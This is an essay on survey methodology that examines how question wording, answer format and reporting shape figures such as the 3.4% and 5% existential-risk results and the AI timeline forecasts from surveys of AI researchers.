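Suppose that every AI researcher in the world answered a survey, so that nobody was missing from the list and nobody ignored the email. The organisers could still mislead their readers by asking a question that people misunderstood, or by misreporting what the answers meant. Let $\bar y_R$ be the respondents' average answer, $\bar y$ the average that the whole target population would give to the same question, and $\theta$ what the organisers want to know. The total error is then

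$$\bar y_R-\theta=(\bar y_R-\bar y)+(\bar y-\theta)$$

A survey's result can be wrong because of who answers (error of representation) or because of the question (error of measurement). Payments, reminders and longer mailing lists can reduce only the error of representation.

### The 3% and the 5%

In the UCL survey, 3.4% of those who answered the question named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI. The median respondent to ESPAI 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first result is a share of people and the second is a probability, although people cite them as opposing evidence.

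The same researchers can seem more or less concerned about extinction depending on what a survey asks. A researcher who is nearly certain that AI will fill elections with false information, and who gives extinction a 5% chance, may well write "misinformation" when asked for her one greatest worry. If the survey asks for the probability of extinction, she writes 5%. Among the same 100 researchers, 58 could therefore put that probability at 5% or more while only three name extinction as their greatest worry.

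The UCL survey shows how much the "one thing" format lowers a figure. When respondents chose from a list of possible harms, 65% picked the use of personal data without consent. When they had to write down their single greatest worry, only 4.0% of the answers concerned privacy. That low figure doesn't mean that the other respondents don't care about privacy, and the same reasoning applies to the 3.4% figure for existential risk.

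An open question also favours answers that come to mind first. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, makes this point about a survey that asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. People who had never considered AI as a cause couldn't name it, whereas asking for its probability introduces the idea to every respondent.

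The coding of answers also affects how common a concern appears. O'Donovan and colleagues list 50 categories, which average 2.7% each, so almost any single concern looks small. Existential risk comes sixteenth, and even the most common worry, malicious use, reaches only 10.6%. The team combines four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) and reports that nearly 25% of answers mention at least one of them. It doesn't do the same for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these would cover between 4.0% and 10.4% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. Some of these answers don't express a fear of catastrophe, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which is an example under "advanced AI". But Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in the Responsible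 AI UK article that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems.

The 5% is also easy to misread. According to Scientific American, the headlines of January 2024 all said, in varying words, that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. She thinks extinction may account for only a small part, since some respondents wrote in other catastrophes.

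Differences in population and response rate may have affected each result, but we can't tell by how much from comparing the 3% with the 5%. The difference in wording would be enough to produce that gap even if the same people had answered both questions. Isolating the effect of who answered would require asking both samples the same question.

The two surveys' most similar questions were about possible harms. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came top, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. Disinformation was also among the top three harms on the UCL team's list. The answers to these questions were fairly similar, even though the surveys used different mailing lists and had different response rates.

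### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI 2023 allows a test of wording because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of its questions. Some respondents forecast when machines would outperform people at every task, and others forecast when machines would outperform people in every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it is 69 years later. Differences between groups of respondents are much smaller. The gap between the old and new venues is about a quarter of a year on the task milestone, and the gap between people with a first degree from Asia and the rest is 11 years.

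Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which was also over 60 years in 2016 and 2022. They point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, people had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which could easily have led them to give a later date.

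Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace people, although both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes the later date as requiring "economic deployment", and busy respondents could have made it too.

The answer format also affects forecasts. AI Impacts gave half the respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17.

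Wording has less effect on trends if the organisers keep it the same from one survey to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. A reader can be fairly confident that respondents' expectations moved earlier, even without knowing which of the two dates better represents what they believe.

The extinction questions show a smaller inconsistency. The version about humans losing control of AI covers only some of the cases in the general version, so it can't be more probable, but its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. The medians overstate the inconsistency. The share of respondents answering 10% or more was 51% for the narrower version and 47% for the general one, a four-point difference that chance could explain. The median doubled because those shares fell on either side of 50%.

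### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest wording effect comes from a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in 2023 and later published as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). Alongside the tournament, they surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first showed people the odds of ten other events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

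If AI researchers responded in the same way, the 5% median in ESPAI 2023 would mean very little. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they did. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and they can hardly all have been trying to express a tiny number. And if seeing examples of rare events made people lower their estimates, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher.

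Her first argument assumes that people have a number in mind before they see the question, but the college graduates apparently didn't. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million in the other format. Her third argument is better, though people can think about AI for years without comparing its risks to the risk of being struck by lightning.

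The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million may lower answers just as a percentage scale raises them. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also warns that people comparing "1 in X" figures sometimes take the larger X for the larger risk. Grace notes that she knows of no other survey that has found such an effect. AI researchers have more mathematical training than most graduates and may be less affected by question wording. The agreement between ESPAI 2023's three versions doesn't show whether they are, because all three asked for a probability. AI Impacts could find out by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" format.

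### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even a clearly worded question can produce misleading results if the organisers report the answers as if they had asked a different one. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts. For one question, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as experts seeing a "23% chance" of it.

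In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning, and the expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" isn't the probability of rapid progress. Let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is

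$$pa+(1-p)b$$

An expert with $p$ = 10%, $a$ = 95% and $b$ = 15% should answer 23%. The answer equals $p$ if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right, and otherwise only by coincidence.

An author of the LEAP report replied that asking about the panel's later judgement lets the institute score and reward accuracy, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. The author at first defended the word "probability", but agreed to add that the scenarios were only the best match of three. By 2 December the institute had changed both the report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

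The correction changed what the 23% meant, though the respondents were the same. It can't fix the answers of people who misread the question. Some probably did, and gave their own probability of rapid progress, which is how the institute's staff had described the figure.

Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and that this could push all the answers upwards. The report's author answered that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Only a second version with different scenarios could show whether the descriptions influenced the answers.

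### Should surveys ask researchers for forecasts?

The UCL team's objection applies to more than the wording of ESPAI. The team argues that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and divided they are. O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, and a single number from each person hides this difference.

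Part of the objection is to how people present the results. ESPAI 2023 found a great deal of disagreement, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A headline median omits this, but a better chart can show it. Adamczewski, for example, redrew the timeline forecasts to show the range covered by the middle half of respondents. The survey's list of 11 scenarios, to which respondents could add their own, also left some room for other concerns.

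The objection is stronger when it is about how firmly people hold their views. Someone who has studied the question for years and someone who guesses on the spot can both enter 5%, and the wording effects suggest that many answers are such guesses. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, warning that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters and that their predictions shouldn't be "seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

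Grace defends such surveys by arguing that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it has to guess how large the harms and benefits will be, and she would rather it used the stated guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and that even rough numbers are enough to refute this.

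This second point is strong because it requires only that researchers answer honestly, not that they be right. The first depends on whether researchers guess better than others would. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions. Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks, while superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, had given 9%, 7% and 20%. Subject knowledge evidently helped, though both groups expected too little progress. Nobody can check the extinction forecasts this way.

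A survey that avoids probabilities can still ask for forecasts. The UCL team asked whether artificial general intelligence is "inevitable", and 51% agreed. That is a prediction with no date, and the team deliberately left the term undefined, so one person may have meant a better chatbot within five years and another a conscious machine within five centuries. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents will have understood the term differently. AI Impacts defined its milestones and tested its questions on people who reasoned aloud, but still got inconsistent dates, 69 years apart. Definitions and testing therefore don't guarantee consistent answers, though readers of the AI Impacts survey can at least see the inconsistency.

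Grace's argument also leaves a gap between the guesses ESPAI collected and those policymakers need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help to a decision-maker who doesn't know whether a given action would change that chance. The report recommends using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and asking how the forecasts would change under different policies. ESPAI 2023 came closer to this when it asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress appealed to 35%, the current speed to 27% and faster progress to 39%, so the 5% median did not mean that most researchers wanted to slow down.
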